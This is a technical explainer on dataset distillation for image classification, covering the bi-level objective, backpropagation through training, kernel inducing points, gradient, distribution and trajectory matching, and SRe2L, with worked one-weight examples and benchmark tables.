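# Dataset Distillation and Synthetic Training Sets Without Recognizable Content

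## What dataset distillation is

Dataset distillation, also called dataset condensation, is a machine learning technique that replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. An optimization procedure adjusts the synthetic examples until a model trained on them performs as much as possible like a model trained on the original data. The synthetic examples and their labels make up the distilled set.

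*Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique under that name. Wang and colleagues compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into ten synthetic images, one per digit. A small network trained on those ten images classified 94% of unseen digits correctly, compared with 99% for the same network trained on all 60,000. Wang and colleagues computed the ten images for one network with one particular set of starting weights, and the images looked like random noise to a person.

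Later researchers have mostly stayed with image classification. Some have distilled text datasets, and according to *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (2025), most of that work also deals with classification.

### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values as input and outputs one score per class. A network's architecture specifies the types, number and width of its layers. Its initialization is the weights' values before training starts. These values are usually random, so two networks with the same architecture can start from different initializations.

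Training needs labeled examples, such as a photograph paired with the class "ship", and a loss, which is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the label. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss rises when that weight rises. One gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

> new θ = θ − η · ∇ℓ(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇ℓ(θ) for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Ordinary training takes tens of thousands of these steps, sometimes millions, each on a small batch of examples.

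Dataset distillation relies on the fact that the choice of training examples affects where a network's weights move. Suppose a network has a single weight θ and predicts y as θ·x, with the loss ½(θx − y)². If θ starts at 1 and the training example is x = 2, y = 6, the prediction is 2, the loss is 8 and the gradient is (2 − 6)·2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.8, and the loss on this example falls to 2.88. The size and direction of the move depend on both the example and the starting weight, so choosing a different example can move the weight to a different value.

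### The goal as a formula

Write T for the real training set, S for the synthetic one, and L(θ, D) for the average loss of a network with weights θ on a dataset D. For a fixed and small number of synthetic examples, the task is:

> find the S that minimizes L(θ(S), T), where θ(S) is the θ that minimizes L(θ, S)

Dataset distillation trains a network on a synthetic set S, measures the network's loss on the real data T, and changes S to reduce that loss. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) and *A Survey on Dataset Distillation* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) both state the problem this way. It is a bi-level optimization because every evaluation of the outer goal (low loss on T) requires solving an inner problem (training a network on S). Solving the exact problem therefore takes a lot of computation, and much of the field's history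 consists of methods for avoiding it.

The formula has variants. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025) averages the outer loss over many random initializations, so that S has to work for networks that start from different weights. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (Mittal, Mehra and Kimball, 2026) minimizes the gap between the loss on new data of a model trained on S and that of a model trained on T. Taken literally, this version penalizes a distilled set that trains a better model than the real data does. This seldom matters, because distilled sets do worse than the full data at the sizes researchers usually test.

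None of these versions contains a term for what the examples look like or whether they are true. In the one-weight network, suppose the real data follow the rule y = 3x, so the ideal weight is 3. The synthetic example x = 2, y = 12 moves the weight from 1 to exactly 3 in one step, although no real example pairs 2 with 12. It works only from that starting weight; a network that starts at 0 ends at 2.4. For one example to bring every starting weight to 3 in a single step at the same learning rate, it must have x ≈ 3.16 and y ≈ 9.49 (or both with their signs flipped), which does follow the rule y = 3x. A single weight proves little about networks with millions of them, but it shows how an example can be useful for training without resembling the data it replaces.

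### Knowledge distillation, coresets and generated data

Wang and colleagues took their inspiration for dataset distillation from knowledge distillation, an older technique that trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Knowledge distillation changes the model and can leave the data as they are, whereas dataset distillation keeps the model and shrinks the data. Papers on dataset distillation also use the terms "teacher" and "student". The teacher, which many papers call an expert, is a network that is trained on the full data and whose outputs or weights guide the distillation. The student is the network trained on the distilled set.

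The teacher's outputs are useful because they show which classes resemble each other, as well as giving the right answer. A hard label names only one class, while a soft label gives every class a probability or weight. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) uses the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives it only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot.

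In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher network on all of MNIST, then removed every 3 from the images and trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for the rest. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly. Most of its errors came from its bias parameter for "3", which was far too low. After they raised it to the value that worked best on the test set, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. A person inspecting the student's training images would have found no 3s, even though the soft labels on the other nine digits had taught it to recognize them.

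Dataset distillation and knowledge distillation now overlap. The original dataset distillation method used hard labels. *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019) allowed the labels to take any real value and optimized them along with the pixels, and many later methods attach a teacher model's soft labels to the finished images. Datasets with a teacher's labels are partly a product of knowledge distillation, which makes it harder to determine what the synthetic images contribute.

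A coreset is a small subset of real examples chosen to stand in for the full data. Mittal and colleagues define coreset selection and distillation by the same formula, except that a coreset must be a subset of T. Every coreset is therefore also a candidate distilled set, so the best distilled set of a given size can't be worse than the best coreset of that size. Actual methods need not find the best set, so distillation may not win in practice, though researchers have often expected it to for this reason. When Mittal and colleagues compared seven recent distillation methods with four ways of choosing real images, the best coresets matched or beat the distilled sets on ImageNet-1K, the largest benchmark in common use.

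Ordinary synthetic data comes from an image or text generator, which produces samples that resemble its own training data. People add these samples to a training set or use them in place of one. Dataset distillation, as Wang and colleagues conceived it, instead computes each sample so that a student trained on it will do well on the real data. The two have become harder to distinguish. Six of the seven methods in the comparison by Mittal and colleagues use a generative model, typically a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. Some fine-tune the generator so that its output makes a better small training set, and others leave it unchanged and steer the sampling. *Difficulty-guided Sampling* (2026), which proposes a generative method, describes generative distillation as producing high-quality images.

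### Sizes and benchmarks

The size of a distilled set is usually measured in images per class (IPC), commonly 1, 10 or 50. For a dataset with 100 classes, an IPC of 10 means 1,000 images. IPC can mislead because it doesn't count labels, so two sets with the same IPC can hold very different amounts of information. Qin and colleagues point out that SRe2L, a widely used method, stores 300 soft labels for every image, one for each of 300 altered versions of it.

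Four benchmarks recur in this literature.

| Benchmark | Classes | Training images | Image size in pixels | Distilled set at 10 IPC | Accuracy with full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 28 × 28, grayscale | 100 images (0.17%) | 99% (LeNet) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 32 × 32, color | 100 images (0.2%) | 81.5% (ConvNet) |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 64 × 64, color | 2,000 images (2%) | 38.5% (ConvNet) |
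| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | varies, color | 10,000 images (0.8%) | 76.1% (ResNet-50) |

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet each have a further 10,000 images for testing. ImageNet-1K has 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains small images of everyday things such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. TinyImageNet and ImageNet-1K cover far more categories, many of them similar. ImageNet-1K, for example, includes 120 dog breeds.

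The MNIST accuracy in the table comes from Wang and colleagues, and the other three come from Qin and colleagues. LeNet and ConvNet are small networks, and ResNet-50 is larger. These accuracies are well below the best anyone has achieved. Krizhevsky, one of the creators of CIFAR-10, lists an early convolutional network that reached 89% on it. The fair comparison for a distilled set is the same network trained on the full data, with blind guessing as the low end of the scale. Guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet, so a score of 20% is twice chance on CIFAR-10 and 40 times chance on TinyImageNet.

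A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, 1,024 for each of three colors, and the full training set contains about 154 million values. A distilled set with one image per class has only 30,720 for the optimizer to adjust.

Researchers score a distilled set by training a new student model on it from scratch and testing the student on real images. Mittal and colleagues separate a hard-label test, in which the student sees only the class assigned to each image, from soft-label tests, in which one or more teachers trained on the full data also supply labels. With ten images per class on ImageNet-1K, a ResNet-18 trained on their best distilled set reaches 15.6% accuracy with hard labels and 46.0% with soft labels from a single teacher.

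### Why researchers wanted distilled sets

The main practical reason for dataset distillation was to reduce the computation needed for training. Datasets have grown (Liu and Du cite CLIP, which was trained on more than 400 million pairs of images and text), and some kinds of research train many networks on the same data. Someone comparing hundreds of architectures could in theory train each on a few hundred synthetic images, then train only the best one on the full dataset. But every distillation method that Mittal and colleagues catalog needs the full training data to build the small set, and many also need a classifier or generator trained on that data. Distillation therefore yields a saving only when someone uses the distilled set many times or uses it where the full data can't go.

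Continual learning is an example of the second kind. A network that learns tasks one after another tends to get worse at the earlier ones, and a common remedy is to keep a few old examples in memory and train on them again. If memory has room for only ten images per class, those images need to be informative.

Another use is data sharing. A hospital that isn't allowed to release patient scans might release a distilled set made from them. In federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data, each could send a distilled set instead of its records. Geng and colleagues list both uses under privacy protection. Whether distilled sets protect privacy has to be measured, but some of their appeal comes from the noise-like images, since a picture in which nobody can see a patient seems unlikely to expose one.

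Wang and colleagues also wanted to know how much information a training set contains and how far it can be compressed.

### Recognizable and unrecognizable sets

Wang and colleagues showed on MNIST that images unlike anything in nature can train small networks to classify real images. Before their experiments, it was unclear whether this was possible. They note that it goes against conventional wisdom, because the training images do not follow the same distribution as the test images.

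Only some distilled sets lack recognizable content. The noise-like images came from optimizing for a single known initialization. When Wang and colleagues optimized for random initializations instead, the images showed features of their classes, and one CIFAR-10 image clearly suggested a ship. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022) reports that many of its TinyImageNet images remain recognizable by color, texture or shape. Distilled images made with diffusion models can pass for ordinary photographs.

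Dataset distillation bears on a common safeguard, which is checking training data by looking at it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how paid workers saw each candidate image next to the definition of a class and voted on whether the image contained the object. The organizers later checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. Careful checks like these establish that the pictures match their labels, but we can use them to judge the resulting model only if a network learns from a picture roughly what a person sees in it.

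A person looking at the ten noisy MNIST images cannot tell what a model will learn from them, but would at least notice that something was odd. Recognizable sets are harder to judge, because someone who sees a ship labeled "ship" has no obvious reason to look further, even though the optimizer that produced the image could change any pixel to lower the loss.

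## Computing synthetic images by differentiating through training

Wang and colleagues used gradient descent to optimize a network's training images as well as its weights. A trained network's loss on real data depends on the pixels it trained on, so an optimizer can compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels and adjust them to reduce the loss.

### A single step from known weights

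In the simplest case, the distilled set is meant for one network with known starting weights θ₀, which will take one gradient step. The algorithm is:

1. Fill the synthetic images S with random pixel values, give each image a fixed class label, and choose a starting value for the learning rate η.
2. Take one gradient step on S from θ₀ to get new weights θ₁.
3. Measure the loss of the network with weights θ₁ on a batch of real images.
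4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel in S and with respect to η, and adjust both slightly to lower the loss.
5. Return to θ₀ and repeat from step 2 with the changed images and a new real batch.

With T again standing for the real data, the network's update and the goal of the optimization are:

> θ₁ = θ₀ − η · ∇L(θ₀, S)
>
> find the S and η that minimize L(θ₁, T) = L(θ₀ − η · ∇L(θ₀, S), T)

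Step 4 uses the chain rule. Changing a pixel changes the gradient on S, which changes θ₁, which changes the loss on the real images. Since the calculation includes the derivative of a gradient, the loss function has to be twice differentiable.

The one-weight network from the previous section starts at θ₀ = 1, and a step on the synthetic example x = 2, y = 6 with η = 0.1 moves the weight to θ₁ = 1.8. Suppose the real data consist of the single example x = 1, y = 3, on which the loss is then ½(1.8 − 3)² = 0.72. A small increase in the synthetic x raises θ₁ by 0.2 times that increase, and a small increase in η raises θ₁ by 8 times that increase. The real loss falls at a rate of 1.2 as θ₁ rises, so its gradient is −0.24 for x and −9.6 for η. If the optimizer subtracts 0.01 times each gradient, x becomes 2.0024 and η becomes 0.196. A step from θ₀ = 1 with these values gives a weight of about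 2.57, and the real loss drops to about 0.09.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from the learning rate. In this method, the student receives the learning rates along with the images and their labels.

When the starting weights are unknown, the algorithm draws several random values of θ₀ in each round and adds up the resulting losses, which makes the problem much harder.

### Many steps and their cost

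To get more out of the images, Wang and colleagues let the network take several steps, each on its own batch of synthetic images and with its own learning rate:

> θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − ηᵢ · ∇L(θᵢ, Sᵢ)

The network can also go through the sequence more than once, with new learning rates for each pass. Ten steps and three passes make 30 updates. The optimizer computes the loss on real images only after the last update, then backpropagates it through all 30. Wang and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of images, several steps on a few images each worked far better than one step on all of them.

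Researchers call this tracing backpropagation through time, a name that comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. Suppose for simplicity that the network takes n steps on the same S with the same η. Feng, Vedantam and Kempe (2023), in *Embarassingly Simple Dataset Distillation*, write out the gradient for the synthetic images, which in slightly simplified notation is:

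> gradient for S = −η · g · Σₜ (I − ηHₙ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηHₜ₊₁) · Mₜ

The sum has one term for every step t. g is the gradient of the real loss at the final weights, and Mₜ describes how the network's gradient at step t changes with each synthetic pixel. Hⱼ is the Hessian at step j, a table of the second derivatives of the synthetic loss for every pair of weights. The chain of brackets accounts for the later steps, because if a pixel changes the weights at step t, every later step starts from different weights.

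The Hessian of a network with 100,000 weights has 10 billion entries, and it changes at each training step. Wang and colleagues avoided building these matrices by computing only the product of each Hessian with a vector, which standard software can do efficiently. But the computation still runs backward through every step and needs the intermediate states of the whole run, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

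Long runs also make the gradient unreliable. In the one-weight example, the Hessian is x² = 4, so each bracket equals 1 − 0.1 · 4 = 0.6. After ten more steps, less than 1% of the first step's effect remains. A neural network's loss curves downward in some directions, where the brackets exceed 1. With a second derivative of −1 and the same learning rate, each bracket is 1.1, and a hundred of them multiply the effect by almost 14,000. Feng and colleagues observed this instability when they backpropagated through 120 steps on CIFAR-10.

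### Results with known starting weights

Training on ten synthetic images, with one step in each of three passes, raised a digit classifier's accuracy on MNIST from 12.90% to 93.76%. The same network reaches about 99% when trained on the full dataset. On CIFAR-10, training on 100 synthetic images, with ten steps in each of three passes, raised a network's accuracy from 8.82% to 54.03%, compared with about 80% on the full dataset. Wang and colleagues report that a distillation run typically took one to four hours and used a single GPU when the starting weights were known.

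The MNIST result is less impressive because a simple alternative also does well on such an easy dataset. Wang and colleagues grouped the real digits into clusters, kept 100 cluster centers, and classified each test digit by the centers closest to it. This got 92.2% right, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on 100 distilled images. On CIFAR-10, the same alternative reached only 29.4%, and networks trained on 100 randomly chosen real images reached 21.3%, even with the best of several learning rates and numbers of passes. This comparison favored distillation, because the distilled images were optimized for one set of starting weights, while the real images were tested on 200. When Wang and colleagues distilled for random starting weights instead, 100 images gave 36.8% on CIFAR-10, still well above the result for real images.

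Known starting weights can also come from earlier training. Wang and colleagues started with AlexNet, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and distilled one image for each of the 200 bird species in the CUB-200 dataset. One step on these images, repeated three times, brought the network to 38.76% accuracy, compared with 41.21% for fine-tuning on the full bird dataset and 7.11% for using one random real image per species. The distilled images came this close to the full dataset partly because the network already had useful features for recognizing objects and only needed to be adapted to birds.

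### Kernel inducing points

Backpropagation through time takes a lot of computation because the final weights result from many small training steps. For some simpler models, a formula gives the result of training without any steps. *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression* (Nguyen, Chen and Lee, 2020) used one such model in a method called kernel inducing points (KIP).

The model is kernel ridge regression. A kernel k(u, v) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the model predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training example. With X_S for the synthetic images and y_S for their labels, the trained model is:

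> f(x) = k(x, X_S) · [k(X_S, X_S) + λI]⁻¹ · y_S

The term k(X_S, X_S) is a table of the similarities between all pairs of synthetic images, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the solution stable. With ten synthetic images the table is only 10 × 10, so inverting it is trivial. Putting this formula into the outer goal gives the loss that KIP minimizes:

> L(S) = ½ ‖ y_T − k(X_T, X_S) · [k(X_S, X_S) + λI]⁻¹ · y_S ‖²

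Each round computes this loss on a batch of real images X_T with labels y_T and changes the synthetic images, and optionally their labels, to reduce it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (Chung, Chou and colleagues, 2023) explains that the formula turns two nested optimizations into one. There is no inner training to differentiate through, and only first derivatives are needed.

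The result also no longer depends on the starting weights. If the inputs are single numbers and the kernel is their product, the synthetic example x = 2, y = 6 gives f(x) = 12x/(4 + λ), which is close to the correct rule y = 3x when λ is small. The false example x = 2, y = 12, which worked only from a starting weight of 1, gives roughly 6x.

As a neural network's layers get wider, training it by gradient descent becomes more like kernel regression with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Two images are similar under this kernel if a training step that changes the network's output on one also changes its output on the other. Images optimized for kernel regression with this kernel should therefore also work for training real networks, at least wide ones.

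Images distilled using a network's kernel can also train the network itself, with some loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues distilled CIFAR-10 into 100 images using the kernel of a network with one hidden layer. Kernel regression on these images reached 49.1% accuracy, and an actual network of that design trained on them reached 45.7%. Wang and colleagues' earlier method reached 36.8% with the same number of images and a deeper network.

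In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues set 90% of each image's pixels to fixed random noise and optimized only the remaining 10%. A network trained on 10,000 of these images scored 49.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.5% for one trained on 10,000 intact photographs. Images that are mostly noise can therefore be better training data than photographs, at least for this small network.

*Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks* (2021) moved to the kernels of convolutional networks, which suit images better but take much more computation. The computation for each pair of images grows with the square of the number of pixels, and comparing 50,000 real images with 500 synthetic ones involves 25 million pairs. Nguyen and Lee (2021), in *Training Machine Learning Models More Efficiently with Dataset Distillation*, say that a single distillation could use hundreds of GPUs.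 They report that the infinitely wide model reached 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten images and 80% with 500. An ordinary network trained on distilled sets of the same sizes reached 50% and 68%.

### Unrolling only part of the run

Other researchers kept the real network and improved backpropagation through time. According to *Remember the Past* (2022), earlier work had left momentum out of the inner training. Adding momentum, which makes each step depend partly on the steps before it, improved results considerably, even in fairly short runs. The number of unrolled steps also mattered, which brought back the problem of how much computation unrolling requires.

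A standard remedy is truncation, in which the network trains for the full number of steps but the backward pass covers only the last part of the run. This limits memory use and the number of bracketed factors in the product. *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* (2022) warns that truncation can bias the gradient badly. Feng and colleagues found that with truncation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose faster at first but ended lower than with the full backward pass. A window at the end of the run leaves out the early steps, when networks learn quickly.

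Feng and colleagues fixed this by moving the window at random. For ten images per class on CIFAR-10, they draw a run length between 80 and 250 steps in each round, train a newly initialized network for that many steps, measure its loss on real images, and backpropagate through a window of the last 80. Over many rounds the window covers every part of training, and no gradient passes through more than 80 steps. Even so, the method often takes more memory than training the network directly.

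The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks that start from random weights.

| Method | 1 image per class | 10 per class | 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm (2018) | – | 36.8% | – |
| KIP with a convolutional kernel (2021) | 49.9% | 62.7% | 68.6% |
| Full backpropagation with momentum (2022) | 49.1% | 62.4% | 70.5% |
| Randomly placed windows (2023) | 53.2% | 69.4% | 75.3% |
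| Adaptive windows (2025) | 54.4% | 72.4% | 78.7% |

The three middle rows are from Feng and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2018 result used a different network and the KIP results used wider ones. Some of the methods also optimized the labels, as Feng and colleagues did at 50 images per class, so not all of the gains come from the pixels.

All these methods optimize the images of a set together, so the images depend on one another. Feng and colleagues distilled 50 images per class and then trained networks on a random five per class from that set. With both KIP and their own method, those networks did worse than networks trained on five random real photographs per class. Someone who examines distilled images one at a time could therefore miss much of what makes the set work.

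### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were still developing both approaches in 2025. The last row of the table comes from *Beyond Random*, in which Li, Gou and colleagues (2025) replaced the random placement of the window with a schedule. They had found that windows early in the network's training run helped most at the start of distillation, and late windows helped most toward the end. Their method also widens the window where gradients are changing quickly and replaces each Hessian with a smaller approximation. For ten images per class on CIFAR-10, it cut distillation time from 21.6 to 5.5 hours and memory from 18.9 to 6.9 gigabytes, compared with Feng and colleagues' method.

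With ten images per class, Li and colleagues reached 32.7% on TinyImageNet and 30.6% on ImageNet-1K. The same small networks score 37.6% and 33.8% when trained on the full data. The two ImageNet-1K scores are close mostly because the network is too small for the task. A ResNet-50 trained on the full dataset gets 76.1%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly simple networks.

KIP's original formula works only for squared error, but classifiers usually train with other losses, such as cross-entropy. *Generalized Kernel Inducing Points by Duality Gap for Dataset Distillation* (Aoyama, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends KIP to cross-entropy and several other losses. The method trains a model on the full data once, then minimizes an upper bound on how far a model trained on the synthetic set could end up from the first model. This bound can be computed without training on the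 synthetic set. The experiments cover only two-class problems. On two classes of CIFAR-10, one image per class gave up to 85.6% accuracy, but guessing would give 50%, so the figure can't be compared with the ten-class results above.

The evidence for 2026 is indirect. Most of the methods in Mittal and colleagues' 2026 comparison are generative, which suggests that attention has shifted away from both approaches. Slow computation is a likely reason. Li and colleagues say that, even with their efficiency improvements, unrolling the training run is slower than a rival method that matches the statistics of real and synthetic images.

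## Matching gradients, features or training paths instead

Most later methods avoid unrolling a long training run by giving the optimizer an easier target. They compute the same quantity from the synthetic images and the real ones, then adjust the synthetic images to reduce the difference. The quantity can be a gradient, an average of a network's internal features, or the weights a network reaches after some training. Matching it is a proxy for the real aim, which is to train a student that does well on real data. A distilled set can match the quantity closely and still train a poor student.

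### Gradient matching

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, wanted a network trained on the synthetic set S to end up with nearly the same weights as one trained on the real set T. They expected trouble if they aimed directly at the final weights, which can be far away, with many local minima along the route. So they tried to make both networks follow the same path. Two networks that start from the same weights and get the same gradient at every step stay identical, which *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) gives as the rationale for the method. The goal is:

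> find the S that minimizes the average, over random θ₀, of Σₜ D(∇L(θₜ, S), ∇L(θₜ, T))

D measures how far apart the two gradients are. For each output node of each layer, it takes one minus the cosine of the angle between them, then adds up the results. The algorithm needs the real dataset and a network architecture:

1. Draw random starting weights for the network.
2. For each class, compute the gradient on a batch of real images and the gradient on the synthetic images of that class.
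3. Adjust the synthetic pixels to reduce D.
4. Train the network briefly on the changed synthetic set and repeat from step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, go back to step 1.

The output is a set of images whose labels stay fixed. Step 3 still involves a second derivative, but only for a single training step, so there is no long chain of Hessians.

The one-weight model from the earlier sections shows what a match does and doesn't guarantee. Call its weight w, and suppose the real data are the points (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow y = 2x. With the same squared loss, the gradient is w − 2 on the first point and 9w − 18 on the second, so the mean gradient is 5w − 10.

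At w = 0, the mean gradient on the real data is −10. The synthetic point (10, 1) has the gradient 100w − 10, which is also −10 at w = 0, so the gradients match exactly even though the point breaks the rule. At w = 1, however, the gradient is −5 on the real data and 90 on the synthetic point. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weight from 0 to 1 on both datasets, but the second moves it to 1.5 on the real data and to −8 on the synthetic point.

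Any synthetic point (x, y) has the gradient x²w − xy. For this to equal 5w − 10 at every w, x² must be 5 and xy must be 10, so x ≈ 2.24 and y ≈ 4.47 (or both with their signs flipped). This point isn't in the real data, but it satisfies y = 2x.

In this model, matching at two different weights is enough to force the point back onto the rule. A neural network's gradient depends on its weights in a much more complicated way, and a few images can't match it at all weights. The optimizer only makes the average gap small at the weights it visits, which is why the algorithm keeps drawing new starting weights.

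In the same setup as Wang and colleagues, with ten images per class, Zhao and colleagues reached 39.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 36.8% for the original method. Their method used half the memory and time. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 79.5% to 93.9%.

The method still alternates between training a network and adjusting images, which takes a lot of time. An improved version from 2021 applies the same random changes, such as crops and rotations, to real and synthetic images. This version took 15 hours on one GPU to produce 500 images for CIFAR-10, about as long as training six networks on the full dataset.

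### Distribution matching

Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, dropped the training of networks altogether. Before a classifier computes its final scores, its layers turn the image into a list of numbers called features. Zhao and Bilen took a network ψ with random weights, averaged its features over the real images of a class, and did the same for the synthetic images. The synthetic images should produce the same average:

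> find the S that minimizes the average, over random networks ψ, of Σ over classes ‖ mean of ψ(real images) − mean of ψ(synthetic images) ‖²

Each round draws a new random network, computes this loss and adjusts the pixels. The method takes the same inputs as gradient matching and also produces a set of images with fixed labels. The loss contains no second derivatives, and each class can run separately on its own machine.

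Even an untrained network can provide useful features. Zhao and Bilen cite earlier work showing that random networks tend to keep images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. They also tried networks at various stages of training. With 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 63.0%, and the untrained networks were among the best.

The method matched in less than 20 minutes a result that had taken gradient matching 15 hours. This made it possible to try ImageNet-1K, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Ten GPUs took 28 hours to produce sets with 1, 10 and 50 images per class, and students trained on them reached 1.3%, 5.7% and 11.4% accuracy. These students were poor classifiers, but they did better than students trained on randomly chosen real images, which reached 0.5%, 1.9% and 7.5%.

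One weakness of matching averages is that synthetic images can match the average without matching the individual real images. If half the real images of a class have the value 1 for some feature and the other half have the value 5, a single synthetic image with the value 3 matches the average exactly, though no real image has that value. Another weakness is that the loss doesn't measure whether the features help with classification. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation*, list the use of unvalidated features among the method's main shortcomings.

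Distribution matching is closely related to gradient matching. For a batch from one class, Zhao and Bilen show that the gradient in a network's last layer is a weighted average of features, with larger weights for images that the network classifies badly, whereas distribution matching weights all images equally. *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022) derives a similar result for convolutional layers and suggests that the weighting explains why gradient matching performs better. But the ranking depends on the size of the synthetic set. On CIFAR-10, the improved version of gradient matching performed better than distribution matching at 1 and 10 images per class and worse at 50.

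### Trajectory matching

In the one-weight example, training on the false point (10, 1) matched training on the real data for one step and then went badly wrong. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* argues that gradient matching has the same problem in real networks, because small errors accumulate when a student trains for many steps. It compares weights after a longer stretch of training instead.

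The method starts by training many teachers on the real data and saving each one's weights after every epoch, which is one pass through the data. These recordings are the training trajectories. Each round of distillation then goes as follows:

1. Pick a random teacher and a random early epoch, and copy the teacher's weights at that point, θ*ₜ, into a student.
2. Train the student for N steps on the synthetic images, to reach θ̂ₜ₊ₙ.
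3. Look up the weights that the teacher reached after M more steps on real data, θ*ₜ₊ₘ. M is much larger than N.
4. Compute the loss below and backpropagate it through the N student steps to adjust the pixels and the student's learning rate.

> loss = ‖θ̂ₜ₊ₙ − θ*ₜ₊ₘ‖² / ‖θ*ₜ − θ*ₜ₊ₘ‖²

The denominator is the squared distance the teacher moved. Without it, the later stretches of training would hardly affect the loss, because the weights change little by then.

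If the teacher and student in the one-weight example both take two steps from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the teacher reaches 1.5 and the student, trained on the point (10, 1), reaches −8. The loss is 9.5²/1.5², or about 40, so trajectory matching would reject a point that one-step gradient matching accepts. A false point could still pass if the student always started from the same weight, as in the earlier one-weight examples. Starting from random points on many teachers' trajectories makes this less likely.

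Experiments on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, support the argument about accumulated errors. Matching over a single student step generally did worse than matching over many. When used to reproduce the effect of a long stretch of real training, images from trajectory matching also brought the network closer to the target weights than images from gradient matching did.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for students with the same small architecture, which gets 84.8% with the full dataset.

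| Training set | 1 image per class | 10 per class | 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 14.4% | 26.0% | 43.4% |
| Gradient matching (2020) | 28.3% | 44.9% | 53.9% |
| Gradient matching with random image changes (2021) | 28.8% | 52.1% | 60.6% |
| Distribution matching (2021) | 26.0% | 48.9% | 63.0% |
| Trajectory matching (2022) | 46.3% | 65.3% | 71.6% |

In 2023, Feng and colleagues beat all of these results using randomly placed windows. So at these sizes, differentiating through training could still produce better distilled sets, given enough computation.

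Trajectory matching requires training many teachers and storing their trajectories. For CIFAR, training 200 teachers took 8 GPU-hours, and each recorded trajectory takes up about 60 megabytes. Memory is the larger problem because the backward pass has to cover all N student steps. The method handled ten-class subsets of ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels but not the whole of ImageNet-1K.

### Squeeze, recover and relabel

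TESLA, a version of trajectory matching that needs much less memory, scaled to ImageNet-1K in 2023 using shrunken images. With ten images per class, it reached 17.8% accuracy with a small convolutional network but only 7.7% with ResNet-18. *Squeeze, Recover and Relabel* (Yin, Xing and Shen, 2023) used the usual resolution of 224 × 224 and reached 21.3% with ResNet-18 at ten images per class and 46.8% at 50. ResNet-18 reaches 69.8% when trained on the full dataset.

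Their method, SRe2L, separates the training of the network from the optimization of the images. It has three stages:

1. **Squeeze.** Train an ordinary classifier on the real data, or download one. This network is the teacher, and its weights no longer change.
2. **Recover.** Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the teacher assigns each image to its intended class and the images produce typical internal statistics.
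3. **Relabel.** Have the teacher give a soft label to each of many random crops of the finished images. The student trains on these crops and labels.

The statistics in the second stage come from batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales each feature by its mean and variance over the current batch. During training, such a layer also keeps a running average of both. After training, these averages summarize the features of the whole real dataset. With f for the teacher, s for the synthetic images and y for their classes, the recovery stage solves:

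> find the s that minimize ℓ(f(s), y) + λ · Σ over layers ( ‖μ(s) − μ_T‖ + ‖σ²(s) − σ²_T‖ )

Here μ(s) and σ²(s) are the mean and variance of the features that the synthetic images produce at a layer, μ_T and σ²_T are the teacher's stored averages, and λ sets the weight given to matching these statistics. This is a form of distribution matching whose target is a fixed list of numbers instead of a fresh batch of real images. This stage uses no real data and trains no network in an inner loop. On TinyImageNet with a small convolutional network, one update took 0.24 milliseconds per image and the process used 4.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 12.64 milliseconds and 48.9 gigabytes for trajectory matching.

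Each update changes only a random crop of the image, enlarged to full size, so small pieces of the class, such as several volcano peaks or shark bodies, appear all over the finished picture. Yin and colleagues also tried adding terms that favor smooth, natural-looking images, but left them out because they hardly helped and sometimes hurt accuracy.

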